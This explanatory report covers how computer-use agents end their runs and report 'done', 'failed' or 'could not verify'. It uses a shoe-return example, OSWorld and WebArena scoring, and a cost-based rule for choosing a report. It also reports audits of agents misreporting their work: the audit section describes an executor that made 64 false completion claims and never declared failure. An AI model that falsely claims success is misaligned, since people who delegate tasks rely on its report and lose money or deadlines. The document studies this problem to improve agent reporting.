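# How computer-use agents report failure and unverified success

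## How a computer-use agent works and how its run ends

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface or a web browser, with the same clicks, keystrokes and scrolling a person would use. It is built around a language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. Because the agent works through the ordinary screen, it can operate almost any application without custom engineering. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) highlights this advantage. A person gives the agent an instruction in everyday language, and the agent carries out the task and then reports how it went in a closing message. People delegate these tasks so that they don't have to watch them, so the closing message may be their only information about the result.

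### The loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to return the running shoes from last week's online order and have the money refunded to their card. The agent starts with that instruction and an image of the open browser. The model writes some brief reasoning (the order history should list the purchase) and then outputs one action, a click on the "My orders" link. The surrounding software performs the click, captures the new page and passes it to the model, which reasons again and outputs the next action. The agent goes on to open the order, tick the shoes, pick a reason from a menu, select a refund to the card and press "Submit". Each pass through observing, reasoning and acting is a step, and one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the last action, is a run. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent that repeats this loop over screenshots for up to 100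 steps before it claims completion or failure.

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything about the machine and the services behind it. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on the instruction and its observations and actions so far. The action moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation.

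Partial observability matters most for the final report. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits each state into a hidden part and an observation, $s_t = (h_t, o_t)$, and gives the example of a configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays identical. In the shoe example, the hidden part includes the shop's database, where a return request either exists or does not. The agent sees only a page and has to infer the rest of the state from it.

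A report also concerns one particular run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a starting state and an instruction, and scores each run of the task separately, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same agent can return the shoes on one run and fail on the next, so a good record on the task does not guarantee that the agent's report on a given run is true.

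### What the agent sees, and what the harness does

The two main forms of observation are a screenshot and a text description of the structure of the page or window. An agent that works from a screenshot has to specify positions, such as a click at 300 pixels across and 540 down. Browsers and operating systems already produce a text description, called the accessibility tree, for assistive technology. It lists the interface elements and gives each one's type (button, checkbox, paragraph), its wording and often its current state, such as whether a box is ticked. Web agents can also read the page's HTML, which is longer and contains much that never appears on the screen.

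In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a raw desktop accessibility tree can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, so they kept only each element's tag, name, text, position and size. The tree's quality also depends on the labels that application developers supply. Screenshots avoid both problems and come closest to what a person sees, but the model has to find the right position in the image. Some systems combine the two by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the agent can give a number instead of a position.

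The form of the input affects what an agent can know about its own success. A ticked box may be an explicit entry in the accessibility tree but only a few pixels in a screenshot. Some set-ups also show the agent only the visible part of the page, so it sees an error message further down only if it scrolls.

The harness is the software that shows the model the screen, executes the model's actions and records the run. In OSWorld, the harness first reads the task's configuration file. It then starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a stored snapshot, and downloads and opens the files the task needs. During the run, it converts the model's output, a line of Python code, into mouse and keyboard input. Afterwards, it may save a file or reopen an application so that a scoring script can read the result.

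The harness also determines how much of the run the model can still see. In their first tests, Xie and colleagues gave the model the three most recent observations and actions. An agent with only that history writes its closing message without seeing the earlier screens, so it no longer has a warning that the shop displayed ten steps earlier unless the harness keeps it somewhere. The available endings also depend on the harness, so an agent cannot take a failure action that the harness does not offer.

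### The ways a run can end

A run can end in any of these ways:

- The agent takes a completion action, a command that signals it has finished.
- The agent takes a failure action, a command that signals the task cannot be done.
- The run reaches a limit on steps or time, and the harness cuts it off. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps in their original experiments.
- Something else stops it. The browser or the virtual machine crashes, the connection drops, or a rule in the harness halts an agent that seems stuck. Kumar and colleagues also record a run that the model provider's content filter broke off.

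The agent decides to end a run only when it takes a completion or failure action. A run that hits its limit or crashes may leave no closing message, but the computer stays in whatever state it has reached. If the agent presses "Submit" on the return form at the last permitted step, the shop has the request even though the agent has not reported it.

The failure action tends to have a narrow meaning. OSWorld calls it FAIL, and Xie and colleagues define it as the agent's decision that the task is infeasible, meaning that nobody could complete it as stated in the given environment. This definition fits a case where the agent is asked to return an item to a shop that accepts no returns, but it fits poorly when the shop accepts returns and the agent got lost in the form.

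### Two test environments

OSWorld and WebArena recur throughout research on these agents, and they handle endings differently.

OSWorld tests desktop work on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Its 369 tasks use programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite, the email client Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, notes that most evaluations leave out eight Google Drive tasks, so many papers count 361. XLANG, the University of Hong Kong lab that built OSWorld, has since fixed more than 300 problems in the instructions, in the evaluation and in tasks broken by changes to websites. Its *OSWorld* site dates the resulting version, OSWorld-Verified, to July 2025 and announces a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

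An OSWorld agent ends its run with either DONE or FAIL. The harness then evaluates the machine's final state: a getter function fetches the relevant evidence, and an evaluator function checks whether it meets the goal. For a request to remove Amazon's tracking data, the getter reads the browser's stored cookies and the evaluator checks whether Amazon's are gone. For a spreadsheet task, the evaluator may compare the saved file with a reference copy. The result is a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit on some tasks.

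The original set includes 30 infeasible tasks, which ask for features that the software has dropped or never had. On these tasks, the agent earns the point by choosing FAIL. If the agent leaves a feasible task undone, it scores 0 whether it chooses DONE or FAIL, so admitting the failure doesn't raise the score.

The score depends only on the final state, so an agent that fills in blank spreadsheet cells with a short script gets the same mark as one that fills them in by hand, as a person would. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OSWorld-Pro* that an end-state score hides how and why an agent failed, and they divide more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to grade progress along the way. But the end state is the right basis for judging a closing message, since the message is about whether the job got done.

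For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a store's administration pages, and wrote 812 tasks for them. They host the sites themselves, so they can reset them and inspect their databases. The harness stops an agent after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or if it repeats one action more than three times on an unchanged page.

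In WebArena, the agent has only one action for ending a run, "stop", which includes a field for an answer. If the task asks for information, the answer goes there. If the agent judges the task impossible, it is supposed to enter "N/A", as when someone asks for the phone number of a shop that does not publish one. OSWorld has a separate command for reporting failure. Anyone who counts WebArena's "stop" actions as successes will also count the runs in which the agent reported failure.

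WebArena has one kind of check for tasks that involve finding information and another for tasks that involve changing something on a site. For the first, the harness compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain required words, or have the same meaning as judged by a language model. For the second, a program inspects the site. If the agent was told to place an order, the program looks for the order. If the agent was told to post a question in a certain forum, the program opens the newest post and checks its URL and text.

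Researchers can run checks like these because they control the machines and write down the criteria for success beforehand. The person returning shoes cannot query the shop's database and has no predefined test of success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* points out that many real tasks have no success criterion that a program could read.

### Outcome, check, action and claim

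Four things are easy to run together when a run ends, and the shoes help to keep them apart.

The real outcome is what is true in the world, in this case whether the shop has registered a return for those shoes with a refund to that card. The outcome check tests the actual final state independently of what the agent says, for example by querying a database for the return. The completion action is the command that ends the run. The completion claim is the agent's statement that the task was done, such as "I have submitted your return and the refund will go to your card."

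Any two of these can fail to match. A check can pass a bad result or reject a good one, and Epoch AI's review found serious errors in some OSWorld tasks. An agent can end its run normally, by taking the completion action, and truthfully report in its closing message that the shop refused the return because the deadline had passed. If a harness records only DONE, with no message, the researcher has to decide whether the command alone amounts to a claim. Studies that decide this differently count different things as false claims.

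Setting the claim against the outcome check gives four cases.

| | Outcome check passes | Outcome check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims completion** | True success | False success |
| **Agent does not claim completion** | Unclaimed success | Unclaimed failure |

False success damages a report's usefulness most. The person reads that the return is under way, stops thinking about it, and learns otherwise when no refund arrives, perhaps after the shop's deadline. Unclaimed success can lead the person to repeat a finished job, such as by filing a second return request, which is a nuisance, or placing a second order, which costs money. Kumar and colleagues observe successful runs that end without a completion claim, so counting only claims would miss them.

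The bottom row covers runs in which the agent did not claim completion, whether it explained why it failed, said it could not check the result, or crashed without reporting anything. These endings are very different for a person waiting on a refund.

The columns also need a cut-off wherever a benchmark gives partial credit. Kumar and colleagues count an OSWorld run as a success only if it scores 0.99 or above, so a nearly finished spreadsheet counts as a failure. A message that calls such a spreadsheet complete goes in the false-success cell, as does a message that makes the same claim about a file the agent never touched.

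An agent can also state how likely it is that the run succeeded, instead of giving a yes or no. These probabilities are calibrated when they match how often runs succeed. For example, 80% of the runs that a calibrated agent rates 80% likely to have succeeded did succeed.

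## Done, failed and could not verify as separate reports

An agent needs separate reports for "done", "failed" and "could not verify" because the user's next step depends on which one applies. Suppose a user asks an agent to return a pair of running shoes. If the agent reports that the return failed, the user files it again. If the agent pressed the last button but didn't see the result, it reports "could not verify". The user then checks the order page before filing again, because the shop may already have the request.

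### The evidence each report requires

A report of "done" requires evidence that every requirement in the instruction has been met where the person needs the result, such as in the shop's record of returns, the saved file or the recipient's folder. The evidence also has to be recent, because a later action in the same run can undo an earlier result.

"Failed" requires evidence that at least one requirement is not met when the agent stops trying. "Could not verify" applies when the agent's actions may have produced the result, but the agent lacks the evidence to report either "done" or "failed".

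A task is "done" only if every requirement is met, so one unmet requirement is enough for "failed". *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that work through typed commands instead of a screen. Its labelling instructions classify an agent's self-check as exposing an error, supporting a pass or giving no effective result. One clear sign of an error is enough for the first label, even when other checks pass.

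An agent's memory of its own actions isn't enough to report a task as done. If the agent remembers pressing Submit, that is good evidence that it clicked the button but only indirect evidence that the return went through. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies this standard to a verifier, a separate program or model that judges whether a run achieved its task. The verifier may credit a requirement only if it can cite checked evidence, and the agent's narration doesn't count. A verdict that the agent failed should cite evidence too. If the evidence doesn't show whether a requirement was met, the verifier gives no credit and flags the missing evidence. The score is the same as for a failure, but the flag distinguishes the two in the record.

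The visible screen does not always show whether a task succeeded. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to queue items for playback in a given order. Two comparison judges marked the run as failed, but the app's playback database held the right queue. In another run, both judges accepted the agent's claim that it had recorded the one video requested, but the media store contained three clips.

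### Reports that resemble "could not verify"

Five other reports can sound much like "could not verify", and each calls for a different next step from the user.

| Report | What the agent has grounds to say | Shoe example | User's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not verify | The result may or may not exist | The page went blank after "Submit" | Check the order page |
| Known failure | The result does not exist | The form rejected the order number | Try again or try another way |
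| Infeasible task | Nobody could do this as stated | The shop accepts no returns | Change the goal |
| Refusal | The agent chose not to act | The only accepted reasons would be lies | Decide whether to do it in person |
| Partial completion | Some requirements hold and others do not | The return exists, but the refund is store credit | Fix the remainder |
| Request for help | The run can continue if the user supplies something | The shop wants a code from the user's phone | Supply the code |

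An infeasibility report claims that the task cannot be done in its environment, so it needs more evidence than one agent's failure to do it. A refusal at the start leaves no doubt about the result, but an agent that refuses halfway through also has to report what it has already changed. An agent can request help while the run is still open, but if nobody answers before the run ends, it has to choose one of the other reports.

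*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores an agent's process separately from the outcome. An agent that hits an obstacle outside its control, reports it clearly and tries no alternative can earn full marks for process, but the run still counts as a failure because the user did not get the result. A report such as "the site was down and I did what I could" is therefore a "failed" report that includes an explanation.

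### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent fills in a payment form and presses "Submit", and the connection drops. The request may never have left the computer, or the shop may have charged the card and its reply got lost. The browser can show the same error page either way, so the agent can't tell from that page alone whether the payment went through. It should reconnect and look for the order in the account history. If it can't, it should report "could not verify" and advise the user not to pay again before checking. Benchmarks seldom contain this situation, because they usually run on stable networks or in containers. When *WAREX* introduced real-world instability into WebArena and two other benchmarks, agents' success rates dropped significantly.

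Suppose the agent uploads a file to a folder that it can add to but not open, such as a teacher's hand-in folder. The upload page displays "1 file uploaded". This supports the claim that the server accepted a file, but it doesn't show that the right version is in the right folder. The agent should report the confirmation and add that it couldn't open the folder to check. "Failed: no permission" would be false, because the missing permission prevented the check, not the upload.

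If an agent has uploaded three of four invoices, reporting "done" would be wrong, and reporting only "failed" could lead the user to upload all four again and create three duplicates. The agent has to report the status of each invoice separately. The fourth upload failed if the site rejected the file as too large, but it is unverified if the progress bar vanished without a message.

A search that returns nothing is ambiguous. If the user asked whether any invoices are unpaid, an empty list may be the correct answer, and the task is done. If the user asked for a particular invoice, an empty list might mean that it doesn't exist, or that the agent misspelled the supplier, left a date filter on or read the page before it had loaded. An empty result is stronger evidence that the item doesn't exist when the search covered more of the places it could be, so the agent should report where and how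 it searched.

### The status codes of WebArena-Verified

A benchmark that scores the agent's own report needs a set of accepted reports. WebArena's set contained only "N/A", and Zhou and colleagues modelled the tasks that call for it on the unanswerable questions in earlier question-answering tests. Unlike a system that only answers questions, an agent that has acted on a website may have changed something.

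The software company ServiceNow maintains WebArena-Verified, a corrected release of the WebArena benchmark. Its paper, *WebArena Verified*, describes an audit of every task and a structured answer format with status codes. ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* defines six codes, and none means "acted, result not confirmed".

| Status code | When the agent should use it | Fit for "acted, result not confirmed" |
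|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | It completed the action as intended | Claims a result that the agent has not seen |
| NOT_FOUND_ERROR | The search matched nothing | Claims that the target does not exist |
| ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR | The platform does not support the action | The platform let the agent act |
| PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR | It lacks authorization | It had permission to act, if not to look |
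| DATA_VALIDATION_ERROR | Input is missing or has the wrong format | Nothing was wrong with the input |
| UNKNOWN_ERROR | An unexpected error fits no other code | Closest, but still a report of failure |

ServiceNow describes UNKNOWN_ERROR as a code for unexpected failures, useful for catching a faulty test environment, such as an unreachable website. It would still be the natural choice after a dropped connection. An agent could explain what happened in the optional "error_details" field, but that field is supposed to stay empty when the status is SUCCESS and is used only for analysis and debugging.

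The scoring also gives no credit for an honest "don't know." According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task checks that the reported operation, status and data exactly match the expected values, and tasks that change something typically also check the network traffic. An agent that places an order, loses the connection and reports UNKNOWN_ERROR fails the task if the expected status is SUCCESS. It fails even if the traffic shows that the order went through, in which case it would have passed by guessing SUCCESS.

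Leaving out a code for unconfirmed results is defensible in a benchmark, where the test sites work and an agent can usually go back and check. Such a code might let the agent stop too early. The existing codes also improve on WebArena, and ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* lists replacing the catch-all "N/A" as one reason for them. But they are a poor template for reports to real users, who often have no second source of information.

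Software and equipment testing offers a better precedent. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI, in *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, defines a test verdict as "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Microsoft's *Test Results and Conformance* uses the same three results for Spec Explorer, a tool that tests whether a program behaves as a formal model of it requires. A test is "inconclusive" when it cannot determine the outcome, for instance because it reached a preset limit partway through without finding an error. An agent that presses "Submit" on its last permitted step is in much the same position. However, Spec Explorer fails a program that gives no response when the model specifies one, because it is testing the program's behaviour. Someone paying a bill cannot tell from the lack of a response whether the money has gone.

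### What a good report contains

Most instructions contain several requirements, so one status for the whole run hides too much. A good report gives a status for each requirement, the evidence the agent saw, what it did not check, and the state it left behind. For the shoes, it might read:

> After submitting the form, I opened the shop's order page, which lists a return for the running shoes. I selected a refund to your card, but the page shows only "refund pending", so I could not confirm where the money will go. I did not look for a confirmation email. The return label is in your Downloads folder, and you are still logged in to the shop.

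This message reports the return as done and the refund method as unverified. It also tells the person what to look for, which shortens their own check. Naming the evidence also exposes conclusions that the run does not support. In one *VeriCUA* case, a phone agent gave a plausible answer about the closest park, although a map from 18 steps earlier showed a closer one. Two of three judges accepted the answer. If the agent had cited that map, the user could have spotted the contradiction.

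The state a run leaves behind matters most when the run goes wrong. A half-finished return may leave an order cancelled, and an abandoned purchase may leave items in the basket. A person who hears only "failed" will probably assume that nothing changed.

### Choosing a report by its expected cost

Evidence is often strong without being conclusive, and then the right report depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the task succeeded, given everything the agent has seen. Let $c$ be the cost to the user of checking, $L$ the loss from a false "done" and $M$ the loss from a false "failed". The expected costs of the reports are:

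- "done": $(1-p)L$
- "failed": $pM$
- "could not verify": $c$

"Done" has no greater expected loss than "could not verify" when $(1-p)L \le c$, and "failed" has no greater expected loss when $pM \le c$. The agent should therefore say "done" if $p \ge 1 - c/L$, "failed" if $p \le c/M$, and "could not verify" in between.

Suppose the user needs 2 minutes to check the order page. A false "done" leads to 60 minutes of chasing the shop after the return deadline, and a false "failed" leads to 20 minutes of filing and then untangling a duplicate return. So $c = 2$, $L = 60$ and $M = 20$. The agent should report "done" if its probability of success is above $1 - 2/60$, about 0.97, and "failed" if it is below $2/20 = 0.10$. An agent that is 90% sure it succeeded should report "could not verify", which takes the user 2 minutes. Reporting "done" would take the user 6 minutes on average, and reporting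 "failed" would take 18.

The thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong report would do. If a false "failed" leads someone to pay a large bill twice, $M$ might be 100 minutes instead of 20, and the agent should say "failed" only when $p$ is 0.02 or less. An error page after a payment is therefore a poor reason to report failure.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The task either succeeded or failed. With several requirements, the agent applies the rule to each one.
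- The user checks after "could not verify", does not check after the other two reports, and always finds the truth by checking.
- All the costs are in the same unit, and a true report adds no cost. Redoing a failed task takes the same work whichever report the user got, so that work drops out of the comparison.
- The probability $p$ is accurate. Whether an agent can supply such a number is a separate question.
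- Checking is cheap enough for a middle range to exist. This requires $c < LM/(L+M)$, which is 15 minutes in the example. If checking takes longer than that, "could not verify" is never the cheapest report, and the agent should say "done" above $L/(L+M) = 0.75$ and "failed" below it.

### When another look by the agent pays

The agent can also check the result before it reports. $V(p)$ is the user's expected time lost under the best report at the current probability, the smallest of $(1-p)L$, $pM$ and $c$. A check that always reveals the truth reduces this loss to zero, so it is worthwhile whenever the time it takes, $k$, is less than $V(p)$. If opening the order page makes the user wait half a minute, the check is worthwhile for any $p$ between 0.025 and about 0.992. An agent that is 98% sure may say "done" under the rule, but it should still check first, because an unchecked "done" loses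 the user 1.2 minutes on average.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.90, and the agent sees a new return on the order page in 95% of the cases where the shop has one, but also thinks it sees one in 2% of the cases where the shop has none, perhaps because it misreads an older return. If it thinks it sees a new return, $p$ rises to about 0.998 and it can say "done". If it sees nothing, $p$ falls to about 0.31 and it should say "could not verify". The average time lost after the check is about 0.4 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without it, so the check is worth doing if it takes less than about 1.6 minutes.

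A check is generally worth running when $k$ is smaller than the expected fall in $V$. It has no value if its result would not change the report, even if it is reassuring. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* between estimating how likely a run is to fail and determining whether an intervention would change the outcome.

### The reject option in pattern recognition

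The rule is an instance of the optimal rule that *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the general form, in which the system should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Here the possible answers are "done" and "failed", the expected loss of the better one is the smaller of $(1-p)L$ and $pM$, and the loss from abstaining is $c$.

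Chow treated all errors as equally bad. With $L = M = 1$, the thresholds become $1-c$ and $c$, symmetric around one half. Later researchers extended the rule to unequal losses, which is necessary for reports because a false "done" and a false "failed" cause different harm.

Franc and colleagues also point out that a penalty for abstaining can be hard to set when it is measured in different units from the harm of an error. It is hard, for example, to weigh two minutes of a user's time against a missed tax deadline. In that case, a developer can cap the average loss from definite reports and ask the agent to give as many of them as the cap allows. Franc and colleagues prove that this approach leads to the same kind of strategy, with a threshold on expected loss.

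None of this corrects a bad estimate of $p$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, an agent that is consistently overconfident about its successes could use a stricter threshold for "done" than one based on the costs alone.

### Why an agent should look before saying "done"

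The case for looking first has these steps:

1. "Done" asserts that the required result exists, and the user will act as if it does.
2. Until the agent looks at the state that counts, its evidence consists of its own actions and what the interface showed along the way.
3. The same actions and screens can occur whether or not the result exists.
4. So without looking, the agent has no grounds for a $p$ higher than the share of such runs that succeed.
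5. For many tasks that share is below the threshold for "done", and looking costs much less than a false "done".
6. The agent should therefore look first, and say "could not verify" if it can't.

The third step holds because part of the computer's state is hidden from the agent, as with the dropped connection. Someone could reasonably object to the fifth step, because it depends on the task. When an agent types a word into an open document, the screen already shows the result, and a separate check adds almost nothing. If $p$ is 0.995 in the earlier example, leaving "done" unchecked loses 0.3 minutes on average, so a half-minute check would take more time than it saves.

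The argument therefore supports checking whenever success is less than nearly certain or the loss is large, but it doesn't establish an absolute duty to check. A stricter policy makes sense if the agent cannot judge its own chances of success. Lin and colleagues tested agents built on four models and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. An agent that judges its own success this poorly shouldn't skip a check because its confidence is high.

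The agent must also report only what it can see. It can't confirm today that a refund will reach a bank account next week, but it can report that the shop lists the return and that the refund is pending.

### Three objections

If an agent attaches "could not verify" to every run, the user can't use the warning to separate good runs from bad ones. Take 100 runs, each with a $p$ of 0.90. If the agent says "done" every time, ten reports are false and the user loses 600 minutes. If it says "could not verify" every time and the user always checks, the user loses 200 minutes. But a user who tires of the warning and checks only half the runs loses 400. The agent can make the warning more useful by checking more itself. With the imperfect look at the order page described above, about 86 of the 100 runs would end in "done" and only 14 in "could not verify". The warning should also be specific, such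 as "I could not confirm the refund method", so that the user knows what to check, rather than a general reminder that agents make mistakes.

Checks take time, which the calculation already includes as $k$. They can also change the state, which is a more serious problem. Opening an email marks it as read, and reloading the page after a payment may send the form again. An agent should prefer places it can read without changing anything, such as an order history, and mention any side effect it causes. If the only available check could do damage, it is better to report "could not verify" than to run it.

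*The agent may have misunderstood the goal.* Then it will look for the wrong thing, find it and say "done" in good faith. An agent that believes it should produce a video will be satisfied with three clips when the user asked for one. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve data but only opens the right page. The original WebArena check passed it, but WebArena-Verified fails it because the agent also has to name the type of operation it performed. Checking the screen more carefully doesn't correct a misreading, so $p$ has to include the chance of one. If there is a 5% chance that the agent misread the instruction, and a misread run never succeeds by luck, $p$ cannot exceed 0.95. In the shoe example that is too low for "done", even with a perfect view of the shop's database. The agent can resolve the doubt by asking before it acts. Otherwise it should state in the report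 how it understood the task, so that the user can catch a mistake.

### When the user cannot easily check

The reporting rule treats $c$ as small, but it often isn't for people who can't see the screen. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind screen-reader users a desktop agent for three weeks. They used it on their own computers for everyday work and issued 1,258 commands across 12 Windows applications, mostly in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The agent ran on GPT-5 and played audio feedback after each action and again when it judged the task complete.

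Four annotators reviewed the runs and found that 52.5% succeeded fully. Another 431 runs, about a third, completed at least one required step but not the whole task. On average, these partial runs completed 68.3% of the required steps. The annotators judged what happened in the application, not what the agent announced, so these figures don't show how often agents' claims of completion were true. The runs used models released in 2025 and tasks that participants were willing to delegate, and some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents.

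The individual failures show why a report matters so much here. When asked to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent opened the export option and chose PDF but never clicked "Save". A sighted user might notice the open dialog. When asked for Arial at size 14, it sometimes changed the font but not the size. In another run, it wrongly told the user that Word had no option for custom margins. In Excel, an agent kept adding sheets because it failed to recognise that it had finished, and the user would have to find and delete them.

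Kodandaram and colleagues also interviewed the participants, who wanted the agent to keep them involved when a task was ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify. They wanted it to explain what it planned to do and confirm its assumptions before acting, especially if a change would be hard to undo.

The threshold rule gives an awkward result for these users. If checking takes 10 minutes instead of 2, with $L$ and $M$ as before, the threshold for "done" falls from 0.97 to 0.83, so the agent would say "done" more readily to someone less likely to notice a mistake. Part of the problem is the assumption that $L$ stays the same. If the user discovers the mistake later and the loss rises to 120 minutes, the threshold goes back up to about 0.92. Slower checking has a larger effect on the value of the agent's own checks. At a $p$ of 0.90, a reliable check by the agent is worth up to 2 minutes to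 the user who can check quickly. With a 10-minute check and a 120-minute loss, it is worth up to 10 minutes.

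## How often a claim of success is true

A user who can't quickly check a result has to decide how far to trust an agent's claim that it completed the task. The natural measure is claim precision, the share of an agent's completion claims that are true. If an agent claims completion on 100 runs and the outcome check passes on 80 of them, its claim precision is 80%. Benchmark leaderboards usually list only success rates, so measuring claim precision requires a separate audit that compares each claim with the outcome check.

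### An audit of 361 desktop tasks

Kumar and colleagues carried out such an audit on 361 OSWorld tasks in August 2026. Their agent has three parts, all running on the model Qwen3.7-Plus. A gate investigates whether the task is feasible, a planner writes a list of milestones, and an executor operates the desktop. The executor can call "done" to declare success or "fail" to declare failure. After "done", the software enters a phase called "verifying", which accepts the claim without checking anything.

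The agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71, with one attempt at each. Its mean score, which includes partial credit, was 82.9, compared with 72.4 for the human testers in the original OSWorld study. The executor claimed completion 331 times, and 267 of those claims were correct, a claim precision of 80.7%. The other 64 claims were false and account for most of the 71 failures. In six of the remaining failures the agent ran out of steps, and in one a content filter at the model provider stopped it. The executor never called "fail" in roughly 9,100 calls to the model.

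That leaves 23 successes without a claim. In 20 of them, the gate correctly refused the task as infeasible, which earned the point and ended the run before the executor could start and call "done". The other three reached the executor but ended without a claim. None of the 71 failures ended in a refusal by the gate.

The system therefore did report that some tasks were impossible, but only before it started work. Once the executor was running, it never reported failure. Its instructions probably contributed. One passage tells the executor to call "fail" as soon as it thinks a task is infeasible. A later passage reserves "fail" for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection to the machine, and tells the executor not to second-guess the gate. With clearer instructions, an agent might have called "fail" at least occasionally. But the instructions don't explain why the executor would call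 "done", which the prompt allows only after it has completed every milestone.

Precision was also much lower in longer runs. Claims made within the first ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than fifty steps. Tasks that spanned several applications were the hardest. The agent solved 65 of these 93 tasks, and 27 of the 64 false claims were made on them.

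These rates are too low for a user to skip checking when a mistake would cause much more trouble than checking. In the earlier shoe example, checking took 2 minutes and a false "done" wasted 60. At a precision of 80.7%, a user who accepted every "done" unchecked would lose an average of 11.6 minutes per claim. Even at the 88% precision of the shortest runs, the user would lose about 7.

### A weaker agent on the same tasks

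Kumar and colleagues ran the same 361 tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller, openly released ByteDance model for operating screens. The virtual machines and the 100-step limit were also the same.

| | Three-part agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Failures | 71 | 248 |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| True claims | 267 | 96 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
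| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Runs without a claim | 30 | 147 |
| Successes among those | 23 | 17 |
| Declared failures during execution | 0 | 142 |

More than half of UI-TARS's claims of success were false, but it also declared failure 142 times. If no run both claimed success and declared failure, all 142 declarations came from the 147 runs without a claim of success, of which 17 succeeded and 130 failed. At most 17 declarations were therefore wrong and at most 130 were right, so 125 to 130 of them (88% to 92%) were right. An agent that declared failure at random would have been right about 69% of the time, because UI-TARS failed 69% of its tasks.

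Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the agent better at its work and led it to stop reporting trouble. Their comparison of two agents is too small to establish that. The agents also differ in model, training, instructions and surrounding software, and any of these could explain the gap between them.

UI-TARS reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, the same as the number of runs in which it didn't claim completion. These are probably almost the same runs, since a run that reaches the limit has usually made no claim. If so, most of the 142 declarations of failure came on the last permitted step. Kumar and colleagues don't explain how they recorded these declarations. The model may have chosen to admit failure, or the software may have recorded a failure when the steps ran out. In the second case, the weaker agent ran out of steps more often than the stronger one but was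 no more candid.

Even an agent's genuine readiness to report failure can come from poor general ability. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several Windows applications, includes some tasks that cannot be done. The paper reports that the agent UIPath performed poorly overall but scored well on these tasks, because it often judged tasks incomplete.

### Why precision can mislead

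If an agent claimed success after every run, its claim precision would equal its success rate. An agent that succeeds on 80.3% of tasks would make true claims 80.3% of the time, but those claims would not help the user tell successful runs from failed ones.

The three-part agent succeeded in 80.3% of all its runs and in 80.7% of the runs it reported as done, so a user learns almost nothing from its claims of success. UI-TARS's claims are more informative, even though they are less often true: it succeeded in 31.3% of all its runs and in 44.9% of those it reported as done.

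Bayes' rule separates the two quantities. Let $S$ be success, $F$ failure and $C$ a completion claim. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(F \mid C)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(C \mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds of success after the user has read the claim. The first factor on the right is the odds before reading it, which depend on how good the agent is and how hard the tasks are. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the agent claims success when it has succeeded than when it has failed. A ratio of 1 means the claim carries no information.

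The three-part agent claimed success in 267 of its 290 successful runs (92.1%) and in 64 of its 71 failed runs (90.1%). The likelihood ratio of a success claim is therefore 0.921/0.901, or about 1.02. A claim raises the odds of success from 4.08 to 4.17, or the probability from 80.3% to 80.7%. With only 71 failed runs, the two-point difference in claim rates could easily be due to chance.

UI-TARS claimed success in 96 of 113 successful runs (85.0%) and in 118 of 248 failed runs (47.6%), so it was about 1.79 times as likely to claim success when it had succeeded as when it had failed. The odds that a run had succeeded were 0.46 overall and 0.81 when UI-TARS claimed success, which means that 44.9% of its claims were true.

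A missing claim of success can also suggest failure. When UI-TARS made no claim, it had succeeded only 17 of 147 times (11.6%). But the three-part agent had succeeded 23 of 30 times (76.7%) when it made no claim, so a user would learn little from the missing claim alone.

The 20 refusals distort that last figure because they count as successes even though the executor had no chance to claim anything. Without them, 270 of the remaining 341 runs succeeded (79.2%). The success rate was 80.7% for runs with a claim, while only 3 of the 10 runs without one succeeded. A missing claim from this executor is therefore a real warning, but it occurred in only 7 of the 71 failures. Six of those 7 runs had hit the step limit, which the harness can report without asking the agent.

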